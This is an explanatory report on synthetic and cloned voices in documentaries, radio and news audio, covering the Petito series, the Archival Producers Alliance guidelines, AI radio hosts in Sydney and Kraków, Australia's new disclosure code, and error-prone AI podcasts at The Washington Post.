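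The privacy of the writing may better explain the difference between the two cases. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit research group, told NBC that cloning a voice to read material already in public can be acceptable. Petito, however, had decided to keep her journals private, and in Hickok's view nobody else may reverse that decision after her death. Warhol's diaries were at least as intimate, but he had wanted people to read them, and they had been in bookshops for 33 years. Shirer's books were bestsellers. Gasparro's argument about influencers is weak here, because Petito didn't share everything. Boston 25 News notes that her journals and messages often conflicted with the happy relationship she showed on social media. The series read this private account aloud in a voice recreated from her public videos.

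Yet the *Endurance* diaries were personal too, and nobody seems to have objected, perhaps because a century had passed. If the trouble with the Petito series was that it exposed her private writing, printing the journal on screen would have been almost as bad. Privacy therefore explains why someone might object to the whole series better than why so many people objected to the voice.

Petito herself did not consent to the clone, but the same is true of Warhol, Shirer and Shackleton. Relying on other people's permission is not enough to explain the outcry, because the Warhol series did the same without causing one, even though a licensing department seems a less sympathetic guardian than grieving parents. Unlike Petito, Warhol had left a record of relevant wishes, having talked for years about becoming a machine. Petito was 22 and had no reason to think about what anyone might do with her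 voice after her death. Her parents' approval mattered because they were mourning her, but they had much less evidence of what she would have chosen.

Relatives of other victims disagree about what they would do in the same position. Christy Kennedy, whose sister disappeared 32 years before the series came out, told The Independent that she would gladly use AI to recreate her sister's voice if it raised awareness of domestic violence and missing people. Sarah Turney, whose sister vanished in 2001, would refuse. Turney said that her sister had called for help in her real voice and nobody had listened, and that Turney herself wanted the silence to convey the loss. A family's permission shows what that family can accept, so it unsurprisingly failed to persuade strangers, some of whom may have been imagining their own relatives.

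Petito's recent killing probably contributed most to the criticism of the series. It appeared three and a half years after her death, compared with 35 years for Warhol and about a century for Shackleton. Several complaints depend on the murder. Hickok argued that someone had taken Petito's voice away against her will, and that recreating it "for commercial reasons" was unethical whether or not the family approved. That argument has no equivalent for Warhol, who died after gallbladder surgery, or for Shirer, who described atrocities but was not a victim of them. Petito's death was the only one of these that was either violent or recent, so these cases cannot separate the effects of violence and recency. *Roadrunner* does little to separate them, because Bourdain's death was recent but Neville also hid the clone.

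Emotional effect is harder to assess because it was the reason for using the clones. In a report on AI versions of the dead, Michigan Public (2025) quotes an interviewee who expected those with voices and video to be more persuasive, much as a virtual-reality film affects people more than "something that's grainy and black and white". She was discussing interactive avatars, but a cloned diary reading might have a similar effect. If so, it raises a question of fairness as well as taste. The Laundrie family's lawyer complained that the series presented one perspective as the truth. He did not mention the voice specifically, but viewers may find it harder to question an account when the victim seems to be giving it herself.

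However, strong emotion alone did not turn people against a clone, since reviewers praised Warhol's for being moving. The quality of the likeness seems to matter more. Critics or viewers described the clones of Warhol, Shirer and Petito in similar terms, as monotonous or mechanical. Warhol had cultivated a flat voice, so many people accepted the clone as his. In Shirer's case the flatness was a distraction. Petito was a young woman writing about the last months of her life, and some viewers found the flat delivery insulting. A better clone might have avoided that reaction, but it would not have changed the murder or the lack of consent, and it might have made the series more upsetting.

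The comparison has limits. Most of the published reaction to the Warhol series came from critics and his acquaintances, while the reaction to Petito's came largely from social media three years later, when AI voices were far more familiar and more controversial. Neither set of reactions is a survey of the audience. Still, the complaints about the Petito series are specific enough to show what another approach might have avoided. CinemaBlend's *I Found American Murder* contrasted the series with a documentary in which an actress reads the words of the late crime writer Michelle McNamara. An actress reading Petito's journal would still have exposed private writing, but viewers would not have heard a recreation of a murdered woman's voice saying things she had never said aloud.

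## The Archival Producers Alliance guidelines for documentaries

The Archival Producers Alliance is an American association of people who find and license old footage, photographs and recordings for documentaries. In September 2024 it published voluntary guidelines on generative AI, which cover pictures as well as sound. A film-maker who followed them could not have made *Roadrunner* as Neville did, but might still have made the Petito series.

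### How the guidelines came about

In spring 2023 two archival producers in California, Rachel Antell and Jennifer Petrucelli, were working on a film and searched thoroughly for photographs of a woman from the early 1900s. They concluded that none existed, but then saw one in a cut of the film. The film-makers had generated it and had no real plan for telling the audience, Antell recalled in the Society of American Archivists' *Archives in Context Season 9 Episode 6* (2026). She and Petrucelli contacted Stephanie Jenkins, a New York producer who works with Ken Burns, and the three founded the Archival Producers Alliance that summer.

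In November 2023 The Hollywood Reporter published the group's open letter, which more than 100 people had signed. A photograph had prompted the founders to organise, but the first abuse listed in the Archival Producers Alliance's *New Documentary Filmmaker Group Calls for Industry to Establish AI Guidelines* is the undisclosed use of synthetic voices. Members had seen film-makers generate historical voices without telling viewers, who believed the recordings were authentic. *Roadrunner* had made this complaint familiar two years earlier.

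Seventeen members met weekly from January to March 2024 to draft the guidelines, which the founders presented in April at an International Documentary Association conference. At about the same time, 404 Media's *Netflix Doc ‘What Jennifer Did’ Uses AI Images* accused a Netflix true-crime film of adding fake photographs to the historical record. Lawyers, directors, distributors, insurers and standards staff from the American public television service PBS then commented on the draft. Its main practical advice seems to have stayed the same. Axios' *The fight to keep documentaries real* (2024) reported in June that the alliance was recommending a log of generated material, and the final version also recommends one.

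The alliance launched the guidelines at the Camden International Film Festival in Maine. According to Nieman Lab's *Documentary filmmakers publish new AI ethics guidelines. Are news broadcasters next?* (2024), dozens of organisations endorsed them, including the Directors Guild of Canada, as did more than 50 film-makers, including Burns and Michael Moore. PBS did not endorse them, but the team behind its long-running documentary series *POV* did. The alliance had also sent the guidelines to Netflix, Amazon, Apple and other streaming companies, but Nieman Lab does not name any of these companies as endorsers.

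### What film-makers should do

The Archival Producers Alliance's *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* (2024) covers new material made with generative AI and changes to existing material that could mislead viewers about its meaning. It excludes retouching and restoration. The guidelines would therefore apply to the email read in Bourdain's cloned voice, but not to cleaning the hiss off a genuine tape of him. This is roughly the distinction Neville complained people no longer make.

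The alliance asks film-makers to look for real material first and, before simulating a person, to consider whether they have made a reasonable search for a recording of that person at the time and place in question. It reasons that researchers can find out who made a real recording and why, and then argue about its bias, but generated material has "perceived authority, yet no accountability of authorship." A convincing fake may also be reused in other films and in classrooms. A search alone would not have stopped Neville, who cloned Bourdain's voice because no recording of the lines existed.

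The alliance also recommends a cue sheet, like the ones productions already keep for music. For each generated item, it should list the prompts, the software version, the date, any reference recording and its copyright status, and where the item appears in the film. A documentary can take five or ten years, and Jenkins said in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Archival Producers Alliance* (2024) that such details get lost as people in different cities work on it. Without the sheet, an editor who inherits a folder of audio may have no way of knowing that one file is a clone.

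The advice on consent is vaguer. The Archival Producers Alliance encourages film-makers to consider getting it "when appropriate and relevant" from people whose voices they simulate, and to take extra care when someone cannot give informed consent. The guidelines do not specify who may consent on behalf of the dead or whether a family's permission is enough, so they would not have settled the argument over Petito.

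### Where to tell the audience about a voice

The alliance "strongly" advises film-makers to make clear to audiences what is synthetic, and urges particular care when AI makes a real person say something they did not say. That warning applies to the voice clones of Bourdain and Petito, even though both had written the words their clones speak.

A notice can be a caption, a small mark in the corner, a distinctive frame or colour, or text at the start or end. A narrator or someone in the film can also mention the AI aloud, and the publicity can mention it too. The Archival Producers Alliance warns against relying only on text at the start or end, because people often see films in excerpts. By this standard, the Warhol series, with its labelled subtitles, did better than the Petito series.

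Most of these methods suit pictures better than voices. Antell told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that film-makers would not want to put "generated by AI" across their images, so the alliance borrowed subtler cues from re-enactments, such as a colour filter. A frame around a fake photograph shows viewers which image to distrust. But if the frame appears around genuine footage while a cloned voice speaks, viewers may distrust the footage. A spoken acknowledgement is much clearer for a voice. The alliance also recommends its ideas to podcasters, who could use a spoken acknowledgement without a screen.

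The suggested end credits list the software, the companies and whoever wrote the prompts, but not actors whose performances a model converts. A film could therefore follow the list and still leave out someone like Bill Irwin, who helped perform Warhol's diaries. Jenkins told Nieman Lab that the emphasis and emotion in AI narration can never be authentic to the real person because an algorithm decides them. That criticism is fair for text-to-speech, but in voice conversion a performer makes those decisions, and the performer can be the real person.

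### Jaime reads an old diary

*Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance* (Squire, 2026), a Producers Guild of America magazine article about the alliance's toolkit, describes how Haley Watson handled a change in her subject's voice in the documentary *On Top*. Watson wanted the subject, Jaime, to read from old diaries so that the audience would know what Jaime had felt at the time. Since writing them, Jaime had transitioned and begun taking hormones, and their voice had changed. Watson worried that hearing the entries in a different voice would take people out of the story.

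Watson used an ElevenLabs tool and audio clips of Jaime from before the transition. Jaime recorded the diary entries, and the tool converted the recording to Jaime's earlier voice while keeping the inflections of the reading. This is voice conversion in which Jaime is both the performer and the target.

Jaime wrote the words and agreed to the recreation of their own voice. Their involvement went beyond giving consent, since Watson says that she brought Jaime "through the entire process". If a line sounded wrong, Jaime could object or read it again, which nobody could do with the same authority for Warhol or Petito. Jaime's participation distinguishes the case, because a living subject does not always take part. Adam Bhala Lough, for example, made *Deepfaking Sam Altman* (2025) after failing for months to get an interview with Altman, the head of OpenAI, as Cizek and anlen recount in their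 column for *Documentary* magazine.

It is less clear what the audience will know, because Squire mentions no notice to viewers and the film had not yet come out when the article appeared. Viewers need a notice even though Jaime consented. Without one, they could reasonably conclude that Jaime had kept an audio diary. They might also take the emotion in the voice as evidence of how Jaime felt then, but they would be hearing Jaime's later interpretation of an old text. This would still mislead them, though less than *Roadrunner* did, because nobody is better placed than Jaime to interpret those entries. The remedy is also easier than in any posthumous case, because Jaime can tell the audience how the voice was made.

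### Disguising a witness

Film-makers may also change a voice so that nobody will recognise it. The alliance welcomes generative AI for protecting people who would be at risk if they appeared in a documentary, and it consulted film-makers who had used it in this way. One was Reuben Hamlyn, co-director of *Another Body*, which masks the identities of victims of revenge pornography. He advised the alliance on the ethical and technical choices involved, and he and his co-director, Sophie Compton, later joined its advisory board. Nieman Lab cites the film as a thoughtful use of face swaps. Disguising a voice raises the same difficulty as disguising a face, because the audience should know about the disguise without learning anything that could identify the person.

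The old method, lowering or distorting a voice, makes the disguise obvious, but an AI voice can sound so natural that viewers may take it for the witness's own unless the filmmakers disclose the change. One sentence would be enough, such as "We have replaced this woman's voice to protect her." The disclosure does not need to describe her real voice or say where she comes from.

The alliance's advice on records needs more care when a witness's voice is disguised. A cue sheet lists reference recordings, and in this case the reference may be the original interview. If the production sends the sheet and the linked file to distributors and insurers, they could be used to identify the person it promised to protect. It is sensible to record that the voice is synthetic but store the original recording separately and give very few people access to it.

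Voice conversion may also be a poor disguise, because it can preserve the speaker's rhythm and pitch, which friends or enemies might recognise. Having an actor read the transcript aloud and converting that recording would be safer. The audience would then lose the witness's hesitations and tone, and should know that the delivery is an actor's.

Broadcasters disagree about whether to use AI to disguise interviewees' voices. Current's *How PBS is using AI to improve processes and systems*, an article from PBS's innovation team apparently written in late 2024, rules out voice AI except for making interviewees anonymous, and asks for a label in those cases. CBS News does not allow this use. Its head of standards, Claudia Milne, told Nieman Lab that "plenty of other editing tools" could do the job.

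### The rules at PBS and Netflix

PBS and Netflix can require what the alliance can only recommend. PBS adopted new editorial standards in June 2025, and Netflix published guidance for its production partners that August, according to Tubefilter (2025). The Netflix column below draws on the long extracts in TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*.

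| | Archival Producers Alliance | PBS | Netflix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using AI | Look for real recordings; take legal advice | Discuss the plan with PBS | Tell Netflix; get written approval if the result will be in the finished programme |
| Consent for a cloned voice | Encouraged where "appropriate and relevant" | No specific rule | Explicit and documented for "real talent"; "appropriate permissions" for likenesses of the dead |
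| Telling the audience | Strongly advised, and not only at the start or end | Required where a re-creation could reasonably mislead | No notice required in the extracts, but partners should avoid fabricated statements that look authentic |
| Enforcement | None | PBS can demand changes or refuse the programme | Netflix can withhold approval |

PBS is strongest on disclosure. It accepts a spoken or written notice, or a style that makes a re-creation unmistakable, and it applies the same test to AI material. Its examples of such a style are unusual colours and camera speeds, which would not help with a voice. The innovation team's article also ruled out AI for narration and for editing interviews. The 2025 standards contain no such ban, so PBS might now consider a labelled voice clone, at least outside news.

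Netflix's guidance is stronger on permission. It appeared six months after the Petito series, whose makers would now need written approval to use the voice clone. They already had the agreement of Petito's parents, and they could argue that a labelled reading of her journal does not pass for a real recording. Netflix could probably approve the same series today without breaking its guidance.

### How much film-makers use the guidelines

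Jenkins acknowledged to the Society of American Archivists that the alliance had no mechanism for policing film-makers, so it collected endorsements instead. An endorsement commits a company to very little. Debra McClutchy, one of the drafters, told Keogan in *Work in Progress* that the document was not really meant to set rules, but to help productions work out what was right for them.

Most film-makers support disclosure in principle. In *Filmmaker Survey*, Tyner, Kozanecka and colleagues (2025) questioned 146 independent documentary makers in March and April 2025. When asked what audiences should know about AI in a film, 68% chose how the film-maker had used it, and 64% did not intend to use AI for narration. The alliance helped run the survey, and the respondents may care more about the subject than most film-makers do. Their stated intentions are also weaker evidence than what they put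 on screen.

The survey led to the most concrete instance of adoption so far. Many documentary makers apply for grants with a shared form, the Nonfiction Core Application. Since June 2025, one version has asked applicants who use generative AI how they will disclose it to the audience and, if they will not, why. The International Documentary Association's *The Nonfiction Core Application Proposal Checklist w/ Integrated Generative AI Questions* (2025) also refers them to the alliance's guidelines. Applicants want the money, so they have a reason to take this seriously. However, funders can choose an older version without the AI questions, and applicants' plans can change before the film is finished.

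The other signs of use come mostly from the alliance itself. In 2024 Antell said that one news network, which she did not name, was directing its producers to the guidelines. Jenkins thought more people were using them than at the launch. She seems to have said this in 2025, though the Society of American Archivists did not release the interview until April 2026. The alliance has also made compliance easier with a free toolkit that includes a ready-made cue sheet.

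The use of AI in documentaries has grown. Starling Lab's *After the Rubicon* (2026) describes it as common practice across the field, but says the kind of disclosure is still an open question. In July, Gerut's *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (2026) reported that the company had done the work twice as fast and at half the cost. Some film-makers disclose more than the alliance asks. *Ghost in the Machine*, for example, displays either "AI" or "NOT AI" in the corner of the screen throughout, according to Documentary magazine. But these examples don't show how many productions follow the guidelines, and outsiders cannot count undisclosed clones because cue sheets are internal records.

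Insurers may eventually do more than endorsers to get the guidelines adopted. The alliance's senior adviser, Patricia Aufderheide, co-wrote an earlier voluntary code on fair use, the American rule that lets film-makers quote some copyrighted material without paying. According to Squire, that code changed how documentary makers used the rule and gave insurers the confidence to cover their films. The alliance hopes its guidelines will have a similar effect, and insurers commented on the draft. But film-makers and insurers have less incentive to support the guidelines this time. The fair use code gave film-makers free footage, whereas a disclosure rule takes away the seamless effect that Neville wanted. Insurers worried about lawsuits have good reason to ask who owns a cloned voice, but less reason to care whether viewers know they are hearing one.

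## Artificial radio presenters in Sydney and Kraków

Radio stations have gone further than documentary makers by using synthetic voices as presenters, whom listeners hear for hours at a time. In Sydney, the music station CADA did this for about six months without telling its audience. In Kraków, the public station OFF Radio announced its artificial presenters with some pride and dropped them after a week. Disclosure probably shortened the Polish experiment, because people could object from the first day.

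### Workdays with Thy

CADA plays hip-hop and R&B and belongs to ARN, one of Australia's largest radio companies. In November 2024 it launched *Workdays with Thy*, a four-hour weekday music show starting at 11 a.m., with an AI host presented as a young woman called Thy. Northwest Asian Weekly's *Radio station's AI Asian host sparks outrage* (2025) reports that CADA promoted her as a real person and encouraged listeners to join in live conversations. The show's description, "Hear it first with Thy so you can boast to your friends," does not claim that she was human, but CADA hardly needed to say so because listeners assume that a radio host is a real person.

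In April 2025 the Sydney writer Stephanie Coombes set out her doubts about the presenter Thy in a newsletter post, The Carpet's *Meet Thy*. Thy had no surname, biography or social media accounts. According to BOOM's *Australian Radio Station Quietly Used AI Host for Months*, Coombes also analysed the audio and found that the phrase "old school" sounded identical each time. This is weaker evidence than BOOM suggests when it treats the match as confirmation that the voice was not human. Stations can record a presenter's links in advance and reuse them, so a human "old school" could also repeat exactly, while newer speech models usually read the same words differently each time. The missing biography was probably the better clue, just as circumstances rather than sound had revealed the synthetic voice in the Bourdain email.

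Coombes thought there was a slim chance that Thy existed. She might be shy, or she might be a composite of one person who had recorded her voice and another who had licensed her image. The second guess was close, as ARN had used ElevenLabs' software to clone the voice of an employee in its finance department. According to Coombes's follow-up in The Carpet, *Radio's Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed*, Sam Buckingham-Jones of the Australian Financial Review got the story confirmed later that month, after a couple of other outlets had looked into it. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates broadcasting, reported in *Artificial intelligence in media* (2026) that the same employee was the model for Thy's likeness.

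An ARN spokesperson said that the network had been "trialling AI audio tools", and its chief executive described the programme as an experiment and not the future of radio. Coombes replied that one mocked-up show would have been enough to judge the quality. A trial on air can also test whether listeners mind an artificial host, but only if the broadcaster tells them that the host is artificial.

ElevenLabs promotes Thy as "built on consent", which seems to be true of the employee whose voice was cloned. Listeners, however, were misled about whether a person was speaking at all. They did not know the employee's voice, so the clone did not mislead them about who was speaking, as Bourdain's did in *Roadrunner*. This deception was also less serious because it did not affect the historical record. But music presenters also give listeners the sense that someone else is listening to the same song,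 and with Thy that sense was false.

### OFF Radio Kraków

OFF is a channel of Radio Kraków, a taxpayer-supported broadcaster. On October 22, 2024, it relaunched as what it called Poland's "first radio station created almost entirely by artificial intelligence", according to Notes from Poland's *Polish broadcaster shuts down AI-run radio station after a week following backlash* (2024). Three AI characters presented the programmes. The station gave each a personality, interests and a generated portrait, and described them as "model representatives of Generation Z" who would appeal to younger listeners.

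Mateusz Demski, who had interviewed Ukrainian refugees for OFF, was one of about a dozen journalists the station let go in August. He said hundreds of people had called him, many of them young people who did not want to be the subject of such an experiment, according to ABC News' *Polish radio station replaces journalists with AI 'presenters'*. heise online's *Polish AI program for radio discontinued after just one week* reports that a petition he started attracted 20,000 supporters.

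Marcin Pulit, the station's editor, denied that AI had cost anyone a job. He said the journalists had gone because the audience was "close to zero", and the station maintained it had only not extended temporary contracts. At first he defended the new format, telling a Polish media website that the experiment would be "gradually developed and enriched with new elements", according to Brussels Signal's *Polish radio station U-turns on AI journalists replacing live presenters* (2024).

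He ended the project on October 28. He had expected it to last up to three months, but said that after a week he had gathered so many observations and opinions that there was no point in continuing. He called it a success because it had started a debate about AI, though by that standard even a petition against the project counted towards its success.

Pulit also blamed the press, accusing it of preferring emotionally appealing stories to facts, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also reports that researchers from two Polish universities had overseen the project. Pulit had some reason to feel unfairly treated, because OFF had told the public what it was doing and CADA had not, but most of the protesters were not accusing him of hiding anything.

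### Invented words for a dead poet

On its first day, OFF broadcast an "interview" in which an AI voice imitated Wisława Szymborska, a Polish poet and Nobel laureate who died in 2012. According to Polskie Radio, the artificial presenters and the imitated Szymborska discussed the Nobel Prize winner for the year of the broadcast.

Bourdain, Warhol, Petito, Shirer and Shackleton had all written the words that their clones spoke, but Szymborska had not, and she could not have had an opinion on a prize from 2024. The programme is therefore similar to the earlier example of the dead novelist, in which a chatbot wrote the letter.

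The Wisława Szymborska Foundation had authorised the programme. MCML's *Artificial Intelligence as a Radio Host* (2024) reports that Sven Nyholm, a professor of ethics, pointed to this approval when he stressed the need for consent. Lawyers nevertheless said the interview might have violated the poet's personal rights. Whether or not it did, the foundation's permission to use her voice doesn't make a model's remarks about the prize her views.

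Disclosure also achieves less when the words are invented. A listener who knows the interview is imaginary will not think Szymborska said these things, but cannot tell whether they have any basis in her essays and letters or are a model's generic imitation of a Polish poet. Radio comedians also invent words for dead people, but a scriptwriter can explain the choices in a sketch. A station trying this again could publish its instructions to the model and identify any genuine quotations.

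The British podcast *Virtually Parkinson* invented far more speech for a dead man but caused much less controversy. An AI version of Sir Michael Parkinson, a television interviewer who died in 2023, holds unscripted conversations with living guests, according to Podcasting Today's *Talk show podcast with AI version of Michael Parkinson*. His family and estate consented, and Dominic Lees, the expert who felt deceived by *Roadrunner*, approved of the podcast, according to University of Reading's *Michael Parkinson podcast a 'positive' use of AI* (2024). The software took three seconds to reply, and the podcast's producer, Benjamin Field, told Pods Like Us (2025) that this delay drew more detailed answers from guests. Miranda Sawyer of The Guardian was mainly bored. In a review quoted in Great Pods' *Virtually Parkinson*, she called the result "not, by any stretch, an interview" and preferred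 the discussion afterwards between Parkinson's son and the producers. The mild reception may be partly due to the format, because asking questions attributes fewer views to a dead man than giving opinions would. The title hints at the technology and the publicity explained it, but the description on co-producer Jamie Anderson's page, *Virtually Parkinson*, promises a series "reimagined for the digital age" and never mentions AI. According to Play Podcasts, the podcast ran to 11 episodes, and by spring 2026 there had been no new one for over a year.

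### Lost jobs and borrowed identities

Telling the audience that a presenter is synthetic does not help human presenters who have lost work. In Kraków it made the complaint about lost jobs more vivid, because the station had let its journalists go in August and introduced three AI presenters in October. After the experiment ended, OFF played music without any presenters rather than bringing the human ones back. heise online takes this as support for the theory that the station was cutting costs, but it is also consistent with Pulit's claim that hardly anyone had been listening to the old programmes.

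The loss in Sydney is harder to identify because it may be a job that ARN never advertised. The Carpet estimates that a casual presenter would have cost about A$35,000 a year to cover Thy's shift. Coombes guessed that ARN was paying ElevenLabs a similar amount, which would mean it saved little. ARN had recently made staff redundant, and radioinfo reports that employees feared the network would use the technology more widely to cut costs. They had been whispering about the show for some time before the story broke. By concealing that Thy was artificial, ARN also delayed a public argument about their jobs.

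The Australian Association of Voice Actors, which represents the people who would lose the work, estimates that AI threatens 5,000 local jobs. ACMA's report found no Australian media company that had directly announced job losses due to AI, but employers may prefer not to announce the connection. *ACMA updates commercial radio code with AI disclosure, kids-hours and music debate* (Lee, 2026) links recent newsroom cuts at Southern Cross Austereo, a rival of ARN, partly to automation.

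Coombes's other objection was about race. She looked through the presenters on nine ARN stations and found only one who appeared to be from a minority. If Thy was not real, she wrote, CADA had made "a profound misstep". An invented Asian host would let the station look more diverse without hiring an Asian presenter. Using an employee's voice and likeness does not answer this objection, whatever the employee's background, because that person worked in finance and was not the one addressing listeners every day.

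A notice would have ended the deception but might have strengthened this objection. If CADA had captioned a picture of a young Asian woman "AI host", people would have asked why it had chosen her face.

OFF's characters raise the same problem in a milder form. Nobody who had heard the announcement would have mistaken them for three real young Poles. But calling them "model representatives" of a generation means claiming that they speak for it, and a middle-aged editor using a chatbot could make that claim without consulting anyone under 30. The young people who called Demski were, in effect, rejecting that claim.

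### What Australian radio must now disclose

CADA did not have to tell listeners about Thy, as Dudley-Nicholson notes in *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh*. Australian commercial stations follow a code of practice written by their industry body, Commercial Radio & Audio, and registered by ACMA. The industry was already revising the code when the story broke. ACMA (2025) had published its views on what the revision should address, from indecency to corrections, but had mentioned generative AI only as a source of misinformation.

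The finished code has a new section on synthetic voices. Since July 1, 2026, stations have had to tell their audience when a synthetic voice hosts a regularly scheduled programme or a news broadcast. ACMA's *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules* (2026) describes this as the first time an Australian broadcasting code has addressed AI. Stations may still use artificial presenters, as Samantha Yorke, ACMA's chief AI officer, said in a radio interview. She added that she would like other industries to adopt the same disclosure practice.

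The duty would have applied to Thy, but it is narrow. It does not cover advertisements, weather or traffic reports. Southern Cross Austereo, for example, lets advertisers type in a 30-second script for an AI voice to read, and those commercials need no notice. A human newsreader can also deliver a bulletin compiled by AI without mentioning it, because the rule depends on who seems to be speaking, not on who wrote the words. Because the rule covers hosts, OFF would have had to disclose its three presenters if it had been an Australian commercial station, but apparently not its clone of Szymborska, who was a guest.

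Simon Kennedy, president of the voice actors' association, told Dudley-Nicholson that the code was "not close to good enough". He wants stations to tell people whenever they are not listening to a human. That may be unnecessary for traffic reports, since few listeners form a bond with the voice that reads them. Leaving out guests is harder to defend, because a guest's words are usually the reason for the interview.

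A more serious weakness is that a station may put the notice on its website or social media instead of broadcasting it during the programme. James Cridland, a radio analyst, points out in *New Australian broadcast rules* that ARN could have complied by mentioning Thy on a web page that nobody looks at. A listener who believes Thy is a person has no reason to search for the notice. Cridland contrasts this with Apple Podcasts, which asks for AI to be disclosed in both the audio and the episode notes.

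The code does not apply online either, because ACMA has no power to register codes for internet services. A station can therefore be required to give notice to people who hear a programme over the air but not to those who stream it. ACMA cites a survey in which 31% of Australians aged 25 to 54 listened to broadcast radio online in a given week in 2024, up from 15% in 2021. ACMA's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, has asked stations to apply the code to their streams voluntarily, and expects that new regulations may be needed if they do not.

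Enforcement may be slow as well. Cridland calls ACMA "surprisingly toothless". Its main tool is an extra condition on a station's licence, which it imposes only as a last resort. A station that then breaks the condition risks a fine or suspension.

The Australian Broadcasting Corporation, the national public broadcaster, has a broader rule. Under guidelines it amended in October 2025, programme makers should generally tell audiences when they use AI tools in content or its production. The word "generally" allows exceptions. Programme makers should disclose the use within the programme where practical, and otherwise may use programme pages or end credits. This order is better than the commercial code's free choice, since it is rarely impractical for a radio presenter to add a sentence. The guidelines also cover outside producers, and news staff must refer any use of AI in material for the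 audience to an editorial manager.

In October 2026, Skall urged every American station that uses AI to adopt its own policy on disclosure, consent and compensation, and to obtain certifications from programme makers and advertisers about their use of it (*Special Report*, 2026). Coats (2026) reported in *First Amendment Concerns Delay Radio's AI Deepfake Shield* that the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill to protect people's voices and likenesses from AI copying, stalled in the Senate that month after Ted Cruz objected. Such a law would probably not have helped CADA's listeners, because the person whose voice ARN copied had apparently consented.

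## The Washington Post's AI podcasts and other synthetic news audio

Newspapers and magazines mostly use synthetic voices to read articles aloud, which is a simpler job than presenting. A journalist has already written the words and an editor has checked them, so the voice is the main thing to disclose. In December 2025 The Washington Post released a podcast that used AI to write the scripts as well as voice them. The paper disclosed the AI, but its journalists objected because the podcast got their reporting wrong.

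### Articles read aloud

ElevenLabs makes audio versions of articles for publishers including the Post, Time and The Atlantic, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*. The New Yorker also uses AI voices to read its long articles, which is much faster than recording a narrator. The magazine's editor, David Remnick, thinks readers have largely embraced the AI readings, Tani (2025) reports in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*.

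The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an American magazine about nuclear weapons and other global dangers, described its new audio player in April 2026. The sentence "This audio was generated using an automated voice" appears under the player, with a link to more information. Readers can see this before they press play, and "automated voice" is accurate because AI supplied only the voice.

Some publishers put the label in the podcast listing. The Washington Post describes the stories in one of its feeds on Apple Podcasts as "hand-curated each day and delivered with computer-generated audio". In July 2025 Canadaland, a Canadian podcast company, released an episode about its own AI guidelines and disclosed "voice cloning of Canadaland's editor and publisher Jesse Brown" in the notes. Unlike the Post's label, Canadaland's identifies whose voice the listener will hear.

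The podcast descriptions appear with the episodes in apps that display them, while the Bulletin's label appears only on its website. A clip posted elsewhere would include neither the descriptions nor the label. This does little harm if the clip is from an ordinary article, because a doubtful listener can look up the text, but a clip of Brown's cloned voice could easily mislead.

Synthetic voices can also make mistakes when reading an article verbatim. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Building an audio experience for the Bulletin’s journalism* (2026) reports that staff found the OpenAI model occasionally skipped words or changed its voice or tone without warning. The magazine added instructions to reduce these problems but accepts that the audio will not always be perfect. It also had to split articles into segments of no more than 4,096 characters, decide how to handle footnotes, and leave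 out picture captions. Skipping a word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but anyone can find the mistake by comparing the audio with the published article.

### How the Post made its podcast

The Post released *Your Personal Podcast* on December 10, 2025, to registered users of its mobile app. The app selects about four top stories based on what the user has read and listened to and the topics they follow. In *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized podcasts* (Chappell, 2025), Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product and design, describes the next steps. A language model converts each article into a short script, and a second model checks the script for accuracy. The system then joins the scripts, and synthetic voices perform them.

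Two AI hosts take turns summarising the news and chatting about it, spending less than two minutes on each story. Users can choose the topics, a length of four to eight minutes, and a pair of hosts with names like "Charlie and Lucy" or "Bert and Ernie". Tani noticed that the hosts' speech includes ums, uhs and long pauses. These hesitations make a finished script sound like two people thinking aloud, even to someone who knows the hosts are artificial. Reuters Institute's *The changing shape and new economics of news podcasting*, which draws on interviews with 13 leading publishers in March 2026, found that many publishers instead value the human side of podcasts as a defence against AI.

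The Post's help page warns listeners that the podcast is an early beta and "is not a traditional editorial podcast". A note in the app advises them to "verify information" by checking the podcast against its sources. CADA's listeners had no such warning about Thy, but the Post's advice is hard to follow. Kattleman wanted to reach younger people on the go, who can't easily look things up. Checking every item would also mean reading the articles, which the podcast was supposed to save listeners from doing.

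### The errors and the internal tests

Post journalists began reporting mistakes on launch day. According to Status, a media newsletter, dozens of them joined a discussion on the paper's internal messaging system. Four people told Tani about errors ranging from mispronunciations to invented or misattributed quotations. The podcast also added commentary, for example by presenting a source's opinion as the paper's own position. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, wrote to colleagues that the errors had been "frustrating for all of us".

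The company already knew that the scripts were unreliable. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, describes an internal review of three rounds of testing, in which newsroom testers judged whether each script was publishable and failed between 68% and 84% of them. Testers were told to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, so these figures probably overstate how many scripts contained serious errors, and they are not error rates for the episodes that the public heard. Even on a generous reading, though, the paper's own testers would not have passed many of the scripts. If the second model was already vetting scripts at that stage, it was letting through most of what people then rejected.

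The review concluded that further small changes to the instructions were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes" without adding risk. Instead of fixing the problem, the product team recommended releasing the podcast with a label saying that it was unfinished and could contain errors.

A Post spokesperson told Tani, "This is how products get built and developed in the digital age," and noted that the podcast was clearly marked as a beta. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reports that the Post intended to continue. This defence has some merit. Software companies routinely improve products after release, and a senior product figure at a rival publisher thought the Post was justified because users often ask for personalised news.

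The podcast also poses a risk to people who don't use it. It could attribute an invented remark to a politician, who has not agreed to take part in a test. Mediaite's *Washington Post Staffers Slam Error-Laden AI Podcast Launch* quotes a staffer who rejected the idea that the podcast was a product rather than journalism. The staffer wrote that it was "putting words in peoples mouths" and that journalists would face the consequences.

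Errors are also harder to correct in a personalised podcast. The Washington Post Guild, the union that represents newsroom employees, told Chappell in a statement that the paper issues a correction when a story contains an error, and asked why staff should support technology "held to a different, lower standard". When an editor adds a correction to an article, later readers will see it. The podcast varies from user to user and changes during the day, so the paper would have to work out who had heard the faulty version. Outsiders cannot easily monitor the podcast either, because it is available only in the Post's app. It has no public feed, so Apple Podcasts' disclosure rule does not apply to it.

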